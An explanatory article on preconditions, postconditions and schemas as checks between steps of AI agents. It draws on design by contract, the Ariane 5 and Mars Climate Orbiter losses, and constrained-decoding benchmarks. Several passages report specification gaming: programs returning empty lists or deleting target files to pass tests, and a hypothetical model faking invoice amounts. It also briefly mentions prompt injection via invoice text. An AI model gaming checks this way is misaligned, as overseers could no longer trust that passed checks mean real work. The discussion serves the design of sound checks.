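# Contracts between the steps of an AI agent's task: preconditions, postconditions and typed interfaces

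## What a contract between two steps is

In software engineering, a contract specifies what must be true before a piece of a program runs (the precondition) and what must be true of its result (the postcondition), in a form that another program can check. Programmers have used contracts since the 1980s, mostly to stop a mistake in one part of a system from surfacing in another. Contracts now have a second use in AI agents, which are programs that call a large language model (LLM) while they run and act on its replies. An agent works through a long task in steps, which are bounded pieces of work that each take an input and pass a result to whatever comes next.

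An agent that pays a company's bills might work in three steps. The first reads a scanned invoice and records the supplier, amount, currency and due date. The second looks up the order behind the invoice, and the third calls the bank's payment tool. A handoff happens whenever a result passes to another step, a tool or a program, and a mistake made before a handoff usually looks like ordinary data after it. If the reading step writes 1,250 euros where the invoice has 12.50, the payment step has no scan to check the amount against, and the bank transfers 1,250 euros. A contract could require the reading step to produce a positive amount that appears in the text of the invoice (a postcondition). It could also require that, before the payment step runs, the order exists and nobody has paid it yet (a precondition).

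### Preconditions, postconditions and who is at fault

The usual notation goes back to Tony Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which set out a way to prove properties of programs from their text. Textbooks now write his "Hoare triple" as {P} C {Q}, which means that if the precondition P is true before the command C starts, the postcondition Q will be true when C finishes. The triple guarantees nothing if P is false, and it does not guarantee that C will finish.

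Hoare's own example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It sets the remainder r to x and the quotient q to 0; then, as long as y is no larger than r, it takes y away from r and adds 1 to q. For 17 divided by 5, r runs through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q counts from 0 to 3. The postcondition is

x = r + y × q, and r < y.

He proves that the program satisfies it, and then describes it as a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for correctness. One gap is that the triple is still true when y = 0, even though the loop never ends. Another gap, which matters more for agents, is that the postcondition compares only the values at the end, so a program can satisfy it by changing its inputs. For example, a program that does no division and sets x, q and r to 0 and y to 1 satisfies the postcondition, since 0 = 0 + 1 × 0 and 0 < 1.

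Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, turned such conditions into a programming method he named design by contract. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) explains it with the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs; the courier must deliver it within four hours. Each party's obligation benefits the other, so the courier need not deal with a parcel that is too heavy or unpaid. In Eiffel, a routine's precondition follows the word `require` and its postcondition follows `ensure`. A routine that adds a child to a node in a tree requires that the child exists, and ensures that the child's parent is now this node and that `child_count = old child_count + 1`. The word `old` refers to the value on entry, so a routine cannot satisfy the clause by changing the number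 it started from, which was the problem in the division example.

Eiffel also has invariants, which are conditions on every object of a class. In a binary tree, for instance, each child of a node must have that node as its parent. The invariant must hold as soon as an object is created, and if it holds when a public routine starts, it must also hold when the routine ends.

Meyer treats a broken precondition as a bug in the caller and a broken postcondition as a bug in the routine. A routine also has a bug if it receives an object whose invariant holds and leaves that invariant broken. Since every violation is a bug in either the caller or the routine, he argues that a condition belongs in the precondition or in the body of the routine, but never in both. Run-time checks are then mainly a debugging tool. By default, the Eiffel compiler checks only preconditions, and a programmer who trusts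 a mature library may leave its postconditions unchecked.

### When a model takes the place of the code

That saving depends on code behaving as it did in tests, which a model can't be relied on to do. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, apply the Hoare triple to the places where open-source agents call a model. They conclude that the postcondition there "never holds by construction; it holds only where the program checks it", because no code fixes the model's behaviour, the behaviour varies between runs, and text in the input can steer it. For example, an invoice might contain small print addressed to the model. Testing can sample the model's behaviour but cannot establish what the next reply will be.

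Formal proof does not remove the difficulty. *Lean4Agent* (2026) represents each model step as a Hoare-style contract and verifies, before the workflow runs, that its steps fit together. The proof requires an explicit assumption that a model step whose preconditions hold can produce a result that satisfies its postconditions. It therefore establishes that the plan is coherent, but not that the reading step got this invoice right.

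*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, makes a related point against design by contract, in which the supplier is code whose behaviour one can in principle know. If the supplier is an agent about which one assumes nothing, the contract has to be a postcondition, and a party out of the agent's reach has to decide whether it holds. Preconditions are still useful, but they bind the program that makes the call. For example, Weng and colleagues describe a financial agent that should not ask the model about a stock before it has the ticker symbol. The postcondition check that a trusted library can do without is therefore the one an agent has to keep, which reverses Meyer's default. Responsibility for errors also shifts. When a model misreads an amount, the routine has no faulty line to correct, and responsibility falls on whoever wrote the program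 that used the amount unchecked.

### Types and schemas

The most common contract is a type. A function that computes factorials can declare its argument to be a natural number, and a compiler will reject −3 before the program runs. The records that agents pass around usually have a schema instead, which is a machine-readable description of a result's fields, types and allowed values, most often written in a format called JSON Schema. A record that matches its schema is called schema-valid. A schema for the invoice record might require all four fields, with a number above zero for the amount, one of three codes for the currency and a string in date format for the due date.

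A program can check a reply against the schema after it arrives, or use constrained decoding, which lets the model emit only tokens that keep the output within the schema. Weng and colleagues class a schema pasted into the prompt as an instruction to the model, which goes unverified unless the program also checks the reply. Constraints therefore differ in assurance level, from a request that the model may not follow to a restriction that leaves it no means of taking an action.

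Even a strictly enforced schema is a weak contract. It rejects an amount of "twelve fifty", a negative amount or a missing currency, any of which would crash the payment step or make it behave incorrectly, but it accepts 1,250 when the invoice amount is 12.50. A value like this, which has the right type and format but the wrong meaning, is a semantic error. More rules about the number's format won't catch it, because the validator receives only the record, not the invoice.

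### What a check accepts and what its author intends

Let A be the set of results a contract accepts, and I the set its designer intends it to accept. The contract correctly accepts any result in both sets. Any result in A but not in I is wrong but accepted, while any result in I but not in A is right but rejected.

Both kinds of mistake occur in automated program repair, a field in which software patches other software until it passes a set of tests. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) looks back on GenProg, which evolves patches by mutation and selection and judges them by tests alone. According to the paper, tests are a partial specification, and one can always construct a program that satisfies a partial specification but not the full, unwritten one. In that case, A reaches beyond I. The paper's example of the opposite mistake is a GenProg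 patch for `openldap`, a directory server. The patch limited a certain tag to 127 values, which the developers' fix did not do. The server defines only 30 such tags, so both patches behave identically in practice, but a strict comparison with the developers' fix would count GenProg's as wrong.

A shortcut is a result or action that satisfies a check without doing the work the check stands for. Specification gaming is the general term for meeting a specification literally while missing its purpose. Neither term implies intent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, and many describe cases of this sort, although mutation and selection have no intent. A shortcut also differs from a semantic error, in which the model does the work but gets it wrong, for example by misreading a blurred digit. A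 model that writes 1.00 for every invoice has taken a shortcut, but both outputs pass the schema. A shortcut can even produce the right value, as when a model skips the order lookup and happens to guess the order number. The output then lies within I, and only the record of what the step did shows that the lookup was skipped.

### The sorting example

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* includes an anecdote that illustrates the problem. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a buggy sorting program to repair, along with tests that measured whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which the tests scored as being in order.

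The tests in effect required only that the output y be ascending, meaning that no element is larger than the one after it. An empty list has no elements to be out of order, so it passes whatever the input x is, as do [7] and [1, 2, 3]. A second condition is that y must be a permutation of x, so that every value occurs in y exactly as often as in x. For the input [3, 1, 3], this excludes the empty list and [7]. It also excludes [1, 3], which a looser condition such as "contains the same values" would allow. Only [1, 3, 3] satisfies both conditions, and A and I are now the same set.

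"Ascending" is a property of y alone, but "permutation of x" is a relation between y and x, so the check has to receive the input as well as the output. No condition on the output alone could replace it. If a check reads only the output and never rejects a correct answer, its set A must contain the correct answers to all possible inputs, so for any one input it also accepts the correct answers to all the others. For example, if the schema for invoice records accepts every genuine invoice, it also accepts the record of some other invoice in place of this one.

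Giving a check the input helps only if the step cannot change the values the check reads. The sham division program passed because it overwrote x and y. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the broader fault self-attestation, in which a check applies a strict condition to a value supplied by the party being judged. They require the checker's code and reference data to be in files that the worker cannot write to. They call the empty-list fault vacuity, a term borrowed from formal verification. A vacuous check passes when the thing it should check is absent. They found 47 vacuous checks in their own published catalogue, in code that had already passed review. One was written specifically to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations to known reporters (the series in which courts' decisions appear), so an invented case from an unknown reporter passed unexamined. The count covers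 only one group's catalogue, so it is weak evidence of how common the fault is elsewhere.

### How far a check can see

The sorting example suggests comparing checks by their reach before considering how well they are written. A check's reach is the information available to it, and for an agent there are four possibilities. If a right result and a wrong one look identical within that reach, the check can't tell them apart.

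| What the check can look at | An example from the bill-paying agent | A wrong result that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The output alone | The amount is a positive number and the currency is on the list | The amount from a different invoice |
| The output with its input | The amount appears in the text of this invoice | The subtotal before tax, a few lines above the total |
| The record of earlier calls | The account number came from the supplier register's reply during this run | A faithful copy of an entry that is out of date |
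| The state of the world | The bank's ledger shows one payment of this amount to this account | Payment for goods that never arrived |

The example in the third row is a value-flow check, which tests whether a value derives from the output of a particular earlier call. It would catch a model that guessed the account number, even if the guess was correct. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) also uses contracts that cover more than one call, written as logical formulas over the sequence of an agent's tool calls. In an example about refunds, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation and, if it does, requires the agent to issue refunds only within the authorised limit. The refund call alone, even if well formed, does not contain enough information to check whether the agent stayed within that limit.

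Preconditions can also depend on state outside the tool call. *StateMirror* (2026) deals with coding agents whose tool calls assume things that are not there. It pairs each proposed action with the conditions the action assumes, and describes the state to test them against: the file tree, the working directory, the available packages and the symbols the code exports. An instruction to edit a file can be schema-valid even if the file does not exist, so checking that it exists requires looking at the disk.

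The world can change between a check and the step that relies on it. Meyer noticed this problem in programs that run in parallel. One client checks that a queue has room, but another client fills the queue before the first inserts its item, so the insertion violates a precondition that the first client had just confirmed. The bill-paying agent has the same problem if a colleague pays the invoice by hand between the agent's check and its transfer.

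### What happens after a violation

A program that finds a broken contract can reject the result, repair it, run the step again or ask a person. Meyer allowed a routine two main responses when its strategy fails. After restoring its objects to a consistent state, it can either try again or give up and report the failure to its caller. His example routine prompts a user for an integer up to five times before giving up.

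Repair and retry can both let errors pass unnoticed. A program that fills in a missing currency with "EUR" makes the record schema-valid, but it may also introduce a semantic error that no later step will catch. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that, with retries, the probability of a false acceptance compounds over attempts. If a check wrongly accepts 5 per cent of bad results, a step that always produces bad results has a 5 per cent chance of passing on one attempt and about 23 per cent over five (1 − 0.95⁵), assuming that the check's errors are independent. Their design sets a declared limit on the number of attempts and can pause a run until a person approves.

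When a check itself fails or cannot decide, it fails open if it lets the result through and fails closed if it blocks it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a case of failing open. An experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched target files, until one evolved program deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the scoring function gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives an example of failing closed, in which a travel agent may book a hotel only if there is a recorded rating of at least 7, and a pending assessment does not count as evidence.

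Failing closed stops good work along with bad, so it matters why the check could not pass a result. Bhardwaj and colleagues use three verdicts: pass, reject, and "incapacity", which means the check could not evaluate the result. Incapacity ends the run with an error and never counts as completion. They permit it only when someone has called the checker wrongly or when one of the checker's own protected files is missing or unreadable. The check rejects an empty or garbled file from the worker, because producing that file was the worker's job.

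## Two space missions lost at a software interface

The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996, and NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999. In both accidents, a program received numbers that did not mean what its designers had assumed and used them to calculate a course. The official inquiries recorded what the specifications contained and which tests the teams left out, so we can tell fairly precisely where a contract would have helped.

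### Ariane 5 and a number that no longer fitted

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement and sent the data to a main computer that steered the engine nozzles. One was active and the other was a running backup with identical hardware and software. The units were almost unchanged from Ariane 4. According to the inquiry board's report, ESA's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the trouble began in a routine that aligns the unit before launch and has no use after lift-off. Ariane 4's engineers had let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that a short hold in the countdown would not force them to repeat an alignment of 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and didn't need this, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software. The routine therefore ran for about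 the first 40 seconds of flight.

The routine calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity, as a 64-bit floating-point number. It then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds after engine ignition the bias exceeded the limit and the conversion raised an error. The unit's specification required it to respond to any such error by reporting a failure, storing the details and shutting down its processor. The backup stopped first and the active unit about 0.05 seconds later, which left the main computer with no working unit to switch to.

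A second handoff then failed when the active unit sent a diagnostic bit pattern and the main computer read it as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up under the aerodynamic load.

The engineers had analysed the conversions for overflow, found seven variables at risk and protected four of them. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the processor's workload under 80 per cent and because they believed that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For horizontal bias, this was true on Ariane 4. The project partners then agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables.

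### The Mars Climate Orbiter and a unit of measurement

The Mars Climate Orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to remove momentum that had built up in them. Each firing also changed its path slightly. Ground software wrote the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) to a file, which navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used to calculate the trajectory. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) states that a written interface specification set the file's format and required the impulse in newton-seconds. The software wrote it in pound-force seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the software recorded a firing of 44.5 newton-seconds as 10, and the navigation software read it as 10 newton-seconds.

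Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. After nine months the orbiter reached Mars about 170 kilometres lower than planned. Either the atmosphere destroyed it or it flew on into an orbit around the Sun.

Errors in the file's format were much less likely to go unnoticed. They made the file unusable for the first four months of the flight, so the navigators relied on e-mails to learn when a firing was happening. By April 1999 the team had corrected the format, and the navigators began using the file, which contained the wrong values. In the terms used for agents, the file was now schema-valid but still had a semantic error.

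The orbiter's specification stated the rule about units, whereas Ariane's did not state the limits of the inertial reference unit. But the orbiter project had no check that compared the file with the rule. The investigators found that the developers had not properly used the specification when they built and tested the ground software, and that nobody appeared to have tested it from end to end. Without a check, the rule depended on the developers following it, just as a constraint that appears only in a prompt depends on the model following it.

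### Would a precondition have saved Ariane 5?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, blamed the Ariane accident on the reuse of a module that had no precise specification. They did not blame the engineers for leaving out the protection, because one may skip a check on something one has proved impossible, and on Ariane 4 the analysis was right. Their complaint was that the 16-bit limit appeared in an obscure part of a mission document and nowhere in the code. In Eiffel, they wrote, the conversion routine would have carried this precondition:

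```
require
    horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

They asked whether this would have prevented the crash and answered "probably yes". Testing with the check switched on might have revealed the error, though they doubted that the project would have left it on in flight, because processor time was limited. Their main argument was that a quality assurance team reviewing the code would have compared every call with the precondition of the routine it called, and would have seen at once that Ariane 5 did not meet the old routine's precondition.

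Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, disagreed. He wrote flight-control software for military aircraft and doubted that a review would have gone so smoothly. According to his first draft, someone would have had to write the precondition correctly. The reviewers would have needed the right expertise, and they would have had to read the code rather than other documents, pick this condition out of a large number, and know Ariane 5's trajectory, which the partners had left out of the specification. Tests would not have exposed the problem either, because Ariane 4 flight data would not have violated the precondition, and the main contractor's simulations of the whole flight used a software model in place of the real inertial units.

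Garlington also found faults in the precondition itself. In the version that Jézéquel and Meyer put online, the argument is already an integer, so the conversion that failed would have happened before the check. The printed version has a floating-point argument, which answers that objection. Neither version has a lower limit, so both accept −40,000, which does not fit into 16 bits either. The right value for `Maximum_bias` is also not obvious, because flight software often scales a value to use the whole range of the integer. Garlington's example scales a bias between −25 and 25 to the full 16-bit range, so 20 becomes 26,214. A bias of 30 would then overflow, although a precondition with a maximum of 32,767 would accept it.

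The inquiry's findings support part of each position. ESA's board criticised the lack of a declaration of the unit's operating limits, which it thought "would have served to identify any non-compliance" with the new trajectory. Jézéquel and Meyer wanted something close to this, but the board did not ask for the declaration to be in the code. The board also concluded that a ground test with simulated sensor signals, based on the predicted flight, would have exposed the failure. Such a test needs no precondition, which is Garlington's point. Ladkin (1998) reviewed the dispute, classed the accident as a requirements error and judged Garlington's critique broadly correct. He still agreed with Jézéquel and Meyer that programmers should state their assumptions about ranges, and wanted safety reviewers to examine them.

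Jézéquel and Meyer both later made a more modest claim than their article had. On a web page that also carries criticism from the Ada advocate Robert Dewar, Jézéquel wrote that contracts are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but that it is necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it. Meyer (2000), in the newsgroup discussion *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel*, said that Eiffel alone would not have avoided the bug, but that the habit of checking calls against contracts most likely would have. David Gillon replied that the project had reused a whole piece of equipment, not a routine, and had assumed that its old requirements still held. People who assume that may never start the check. Meyer answered that his method at least makes them ask under what conditions the equipment works, even if they get the answer wrong.

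So "probably yes" seems too strong. A precondition would have kept the assumption attached to the code for years after the original analysis, when different engineers were probably deciding whether to reuse it. But they would still have had to compare the assumption with the bias that Ariane 5 would reach, and no one had worked that out.

### The two missing contracts

Gillon's objection suggests that Ariane needed a contract for the whole unit as well as one for the routine. Written out, with `scaled` for whatever scaling the software applies, they might be:

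```
use the inertial unit on a launcher
    require   for every moment t at which alignment runs
              on the planned trajectory:
              -32768 <= scaled(bias(t)) <= 32767

convert (bias: 64-bit float): 16-bit integer
    require   -32768 <= scaled(bias) <= 32767
    ensure    result = scaled(bias), rounded to a whole number
```

A program can check the routine's precondition only when a value arrives, which on the day of the accident meant in flight. It can check the unit's precondition on the ground, but only if someone supplies the trajectory. Without the trajectory, that check could not have run, so the omission would not have passed as an agreed simplification. The condition is simple in both places, because this was a range error and two constants are enough to recognise the bad value.

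Such a limit would not have helped the orbiter much, because a plain floating-point number such as 10 is equally valid in newton-seconds and pound-force seconds. A range check would have exposed the mistake only if the engineers already knew the correct impulse to well within a factor of 4.45.

A type can carry the unit along with the number, however. In the programming language F#, for example, a programmer can declare one value as `float<N s>` and another as `float<lbf s>`, and the compiler will refuse to add them until the program converts one into the other. The type has to distinguish units and not just physical dimensions, because both of these are a force multiplied by a time. F# also discards the units once it has compiled the program, so they don't survive in a file that another program reads. For the orbiter, the unit would have had to be a field in the file:

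```
write a thruster record
    ensure    unit = "N s"

read a thruster record
    require   unit = "N s"
    require   the velocity change calculated from the record is
              within 10 per cent of the one the spacecraft reported
```

The conditions on `unit` stop a program that correctly labels its figures as pound-force seconds, but not one that labels the same figures "N s". A programmer could easily have made that mistake by copying the label from the specification. NASA's investigators traced the error to thruster performance data in English units inside the code. Types could have prevented it only if a person had attached the right unit to that data.

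The last condition does not depend on the label. The 10 per cent tolerance is only an illustration, and engineers would have to choose the actual figure. The orbiter calculated its own velocity changes correctly, in metric units, and sent them to Earth, but the navigators learned of this only long after launch. The investigators thought that comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the problem. Comparing them with the file would have shown that the two differed by a factor of 4.45 at the first firing.

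### Detection without a sound response

A working check would not have been enough to save either mission. Ariane's software detected the bad value when it tried to convert it, but the prescribed response, shutting down the unit, then destroyed the rocket. ESA's board attributed the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. When a component breaks at random, it makes sense to stop its unit and use the backup. But a software design error affects both units if they run the same code on the same flight, so the rule switched off two units with no hardware fault. An agent that responds to a bad result by rerunning the same model on the same input takes a similar risk.

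A failed precondition check in flight would have raised an exception, which under the same rule would have shut down the processor. Garlington considered this the most important objection to run-time checks in this case, because Jézéquel and Meyer had not discussed what the software should do after a violation. The board recommended switching off the alignment routine at lift-off and considering ways to confine an error to the task that raised it. Stopping only the alignment routine would not have harmed the flight, which did not need its result. The board also wanted sensors to keep sending their best estimates after an error, although Garlington warned that this could hide the random hardware faults that the original design was meant to catch.

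Within a week of starting to use the files in April 1999, the orbiter's navigators could see that the data underestimated the effect of the firings, which left them about five months to respond. They could not measure the size of the error because their tracking signal showed only movement along the line to Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. According to NASA's investigators, the team tried to resolve the discrepancy by e-mail instead of using the formal procedure for reporting anomalies.

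In September the navigators planned a closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. During the last week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The orbiter could not survive below 80. Staff discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise its path, but they had not completed the analysis, tests or procedures, and the orbiter's automatic arrival sequence left no time for the manoeuvre. They found the factor of 4.45 on 29 September, six days after the loss, and recalculated the closest approach as 57 kilometres.

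## Structured outputs with valid form and wrong values

Language model providers have software that can force a model's reply to match a schema, so the next program can nearly always read it. A similar repair made the Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster file readable. The values in a model's reply can still be wrong, and two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often they are.

### How constrained decoding works

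An LLM writes one token (a word, part of a word or a few characters) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it picks one, either at random according to the probabilities or by always taking the most likely. Constrained decoding removes some tokens before the software picks one.

A program called a decoding engine first turns the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules that can produce every text the schema allows and no others. While the model writes, the engine keeps track of how far the text has got in the grammar. From that state it works out which tokens could come next without breaking a rule. It records them in a mask, a list with a 1 for each allowed token and a 0 for each of the others. The engine multiplies the model's probabilities by the mask and rescales them so that they add up to 1. In simplified notation,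 Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the new probability of a token as

P′(token) = P(token) / Z if the grammar allows the token, and 0 if it does not,

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. The software picks from the rescaled list, the engine updates its state, and the cycle repeats until the text is complete.

Suppose an agent takes orders for a pizzeria, and its schema has a quantity field that must be a whole number from 1 to 9. A customer asks for two pizzas, and the model has written `{"quantity": ` so far. With invented probabilities, the next step might look like this:

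| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed by the grammar | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `2` | 0.60 | yes | 0.857 |
| `"` | 0.25 | no | 0 |
| `1` | 0.06 | yes | 0.086 |
| `3` | 0.04 | yes | 0.057 |
| `12` | 0.03 | no | 0 |
| `0` | 0.02 | no | 0 |

The grammar excludes the quotation mark because it would begin a string such as "two", which is the wrong type. The probabilities of the allowed tokens add up to Z = 0.70, so the probability of `2` rises from 0.60 to 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.857. If the software picks `2`, the grammar then allows only the closing brace, because another digit would make the number at least 20.

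Now suppose the customer asks for twelve pizzas. The model assigns probabilities of 0.90 to `12`, 0.06 to `1` and 0.04 to `2`. The mask removes `12`, which leaves Z = 0.10, so the quantity in the record is `1` with probability 0.6 or `2` with probability 0.4. Both records are schema-valid. A program that checked the schema only after the reply would have received `12`, rejected it and perhaps asked the customer what to do. The mask has therefore replaced an error that a program could detect with a semantic error.

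### What providers guarantee

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs*, replies always match the schema the developer supplies, so developers need not worry about a missing field or a value outside a fixed list. An older feature, JSON mode, guarantees only that the reply is valid JSON. The guide also lists exceptions: the model may refuse a request for safety reasons, the reply may be cut off at the length limit, and some JSON Schema features are unavailable.

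A program can detect the first two, refusals and truncated replies, but it has to check two fields. The field that gives the reason for stopping shows whether a reply was truncated. In the example refusal in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, that field contains "stop", and the refusal text is in a separate field. A program that checks only the reason for stopping will treat that refusal as a finished answer.

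Unsupported schema features are harder to notice. An engine can respond to a keyword it can't enforce by rejecting the schema or ignoring the keyword. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six engines on almost 10,000 schemas from real software, counting how many schemas each engine accepted and for how many the output then passed a separate validator. On a set of difficult schemas from GitHub, the open-source engine XGrammar accepted 69 per cent but produced valid output for only 28 per cent. OpenAI's engine accepted 9 per cent and produced valid output for practically all of those. The two engines ran with different models, so these figures don't rank them, but their policies differed. OpenAI's engine rejected most of the schemas, whereas XGrammar accepted most and sometimes relied on the model to follow constraints it did not enforce.

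The same team ran the official tests for JSON Schema, which cover 45 groups of features. XGrammar let through at least one invalid record in 38 of the groups, and Guidance, another open-source engine, did so in only one. These results date from January 2025, and the engines have probably improved. Still, a developer who writes `"maximum": 9` cannot assume the engine enforces it. Validating the finished record takes very little computation and catches values that violate a keyword the engine ignored.

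Constrained decoding is worth using despite these gaps. Without it, GPT-4o produced a valid record for 84 per cent of the complex schemas tested in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Constrained decoding can also save time, because where the grammar allows only one continuation, such as the name of the next field, the engine can insert the text without running the model. Guidance does this, and in the tests by Geng and colleagues it took less than half as long per token as the unconstrained model on most sets of schemas.

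### Does a required format make the answers worse?

Researchers have argued since 2024 over whether requiring a format makes the values less accurate. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a strict JSON mode, a prompt that asked for a format, and a free-form answer that a model then converted into the format. It concluded that strict formats may harm performance on reasoning tasks and improve it on classification. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode on a set of medical diagnosis questions. Converting a free-form answer afterwards barely reduced performance.

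Will Kurt of dottxt, a company that makes software for constrained decoding, replied that the losses came from poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues then repeated three of the reasoning tasks with Kurt's prompts and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. None of the four engines did worse than the unconstrained model, and Guidance scored 3 to 4 percentage points higher on each task. Their schema had fields for both the reasoning and the answer.

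The mask could plausibly do harm because it checks only the next token, not where that token leads. Suppose a menu lists "burger" and "cheese fries", and a customer asks for a cheeseburger. The model starts with "cheese" with probability 0.8, which it would normally follow with "burger", and writes "burger" alone with probability 0.2. The mask allows "cheese" because a dish on the menu begins that way, but then "fries" is the only continuation left. The output is therefore "cheese fries" with probability 0.8, although the model would almost never have written that without the mask. An engine that compared whole answers would nearly always choose "burger", but Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, note that nobody can compute this exactly in practice, and existing methods approximate it.

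Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless prove that masking cannot reduce accuracy if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same. The probability of a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The mask divides each of these by a Z, so the correct answer's probability P becomes

P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ),

and since no Z is greater than 1, the result is at least P. In the cheeseburger example, if "burger" is the correct answer, it keeps its probability of 0.2. The mask changes which wrong answer the customer gets.

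The proof holds only if the schema allows the correct answer, which it did not for the twelve pizzas, and the scoring treats any answer in the wrong format as wrong. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model would write "89,000" where the schema requires 89000. The mask blocks the comma, and the model, forced to depart from its usual output, writes 890000. A strict scorer counts both answers as wrong, so measured accuracy doesn't fall, even though a person would have understood "89,000" and been misled by 890000.

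Lee and colleagues measured the two effects separately in six open-weight models, which anyone can download, using competition maths, graduate science questions and logic puzzles in four formats. Asking for a format in the prompt, without masking, lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. Adding the mask under the same prompt lowered it by another 1.6 points, but raised the share of replies in a valid format from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent. Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when they had to answer in JSON.

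Most of the loss seems to come from having less room to reason. In Lee and colleagues' data, 71 per cent of the formatted replies were shorter than the free ones, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) explains why this should affect small models most. They may need to write down intermediate sums, and a rigid schema can force those into fields designed for software. In an extreme case reported in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o mini had to answer hard maths problems through a function call. It wrote the call's arguments without writing any reasoning first and got 10 per cent right, compared with 34 per cent when prompted for detailed JSON.

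GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in maths fell by 59 points when Lee and colleagues forced it to follow an XML grammar, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The grammar allowed these because the field accepts any text. The older GPT-5 nano got 86.7 per cent right with the same prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training for structured output had concentrated on JSON.

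The usual remedy is to let the model reason first and format afterwards. Lee and colleagues did this with two calls, which significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), by largely the same team as Nguyen and colleagues' paper, uses a single call in which the model reasons freely before the engine switches on the constraint for the final answer. This adds 5 to 20 tokens. The two-call method adds another handoff within the agent's task, and Tam and colleagues found that the conversion occasionally introduced errors. A program could catch some of these errors by checking that the value in the record appears in the free-form answer.

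The evidence so far suggests that the loss Tam and colleagues observed is real, but that masking accounts for only a small part of it. Most of these tests used maths, logic or word puzzles, and Lee and colleagues expect a smaller effect when the model only has to extract facts from a text. For an agent that reads invoices, the format's effect on reasoning is therefore a smaller concern than what the schema doesn't check.

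Tighter schemas can reduce wrong values when the task limits the possible answers. Nguyen and colleagues had models join the last letters of eight names and restricted the answer to exactly eight letters. Restrictions of this kind improved accuracy by up to 17.4 per cent, because a model that would have stopped after seven letters had to supply an eighth. But any eight letters satisfy the restriction, whether or not they are the right ones.

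### How many values are wrong in valid records

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on filling in records, giving each model a source text, a question and a JSON schema. In one example, a passage describes the director Hal Ashby as American and another describes Ciro Ippolito as Italian. The model has to list both names with their nationalities and state whether the nationalities match. The benchmark has 5,000 records of this type, plus 209 based on scanned documents and 115 based on meetings. The models received the documents and meetings as text, so mistakes in reading images or recognising speech did not affect the scores.

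The main measure is the share of leaf values (single entries, such as a name or a date) that exactly match a reference answer. On the 5,000 text records, the median model matched the schema 97.5 per cent of the time, but even the most accurate model, GLM-4.7, got only 83.0 per cent of the values right. Singh and colleagues write that models that matched the schema more than 97 per cent of the time got 17 to 31 per cent of values wrong. In their results table, however, the 31 per cent figure belongs to GPT-OSS-20B, which matched the schema only 85.8 per cent of the time. The 16 models above 97 per cent got 17 to 25 per cent of values wrong.

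Some of those errors come from replies that break the schema, because such a reply scores zero for all its values. But these replies explain little of the gap, since GPT-5.4 matched the schema in 99.97 per cent of the text records and still got 17.5 per cent of the values wrong.

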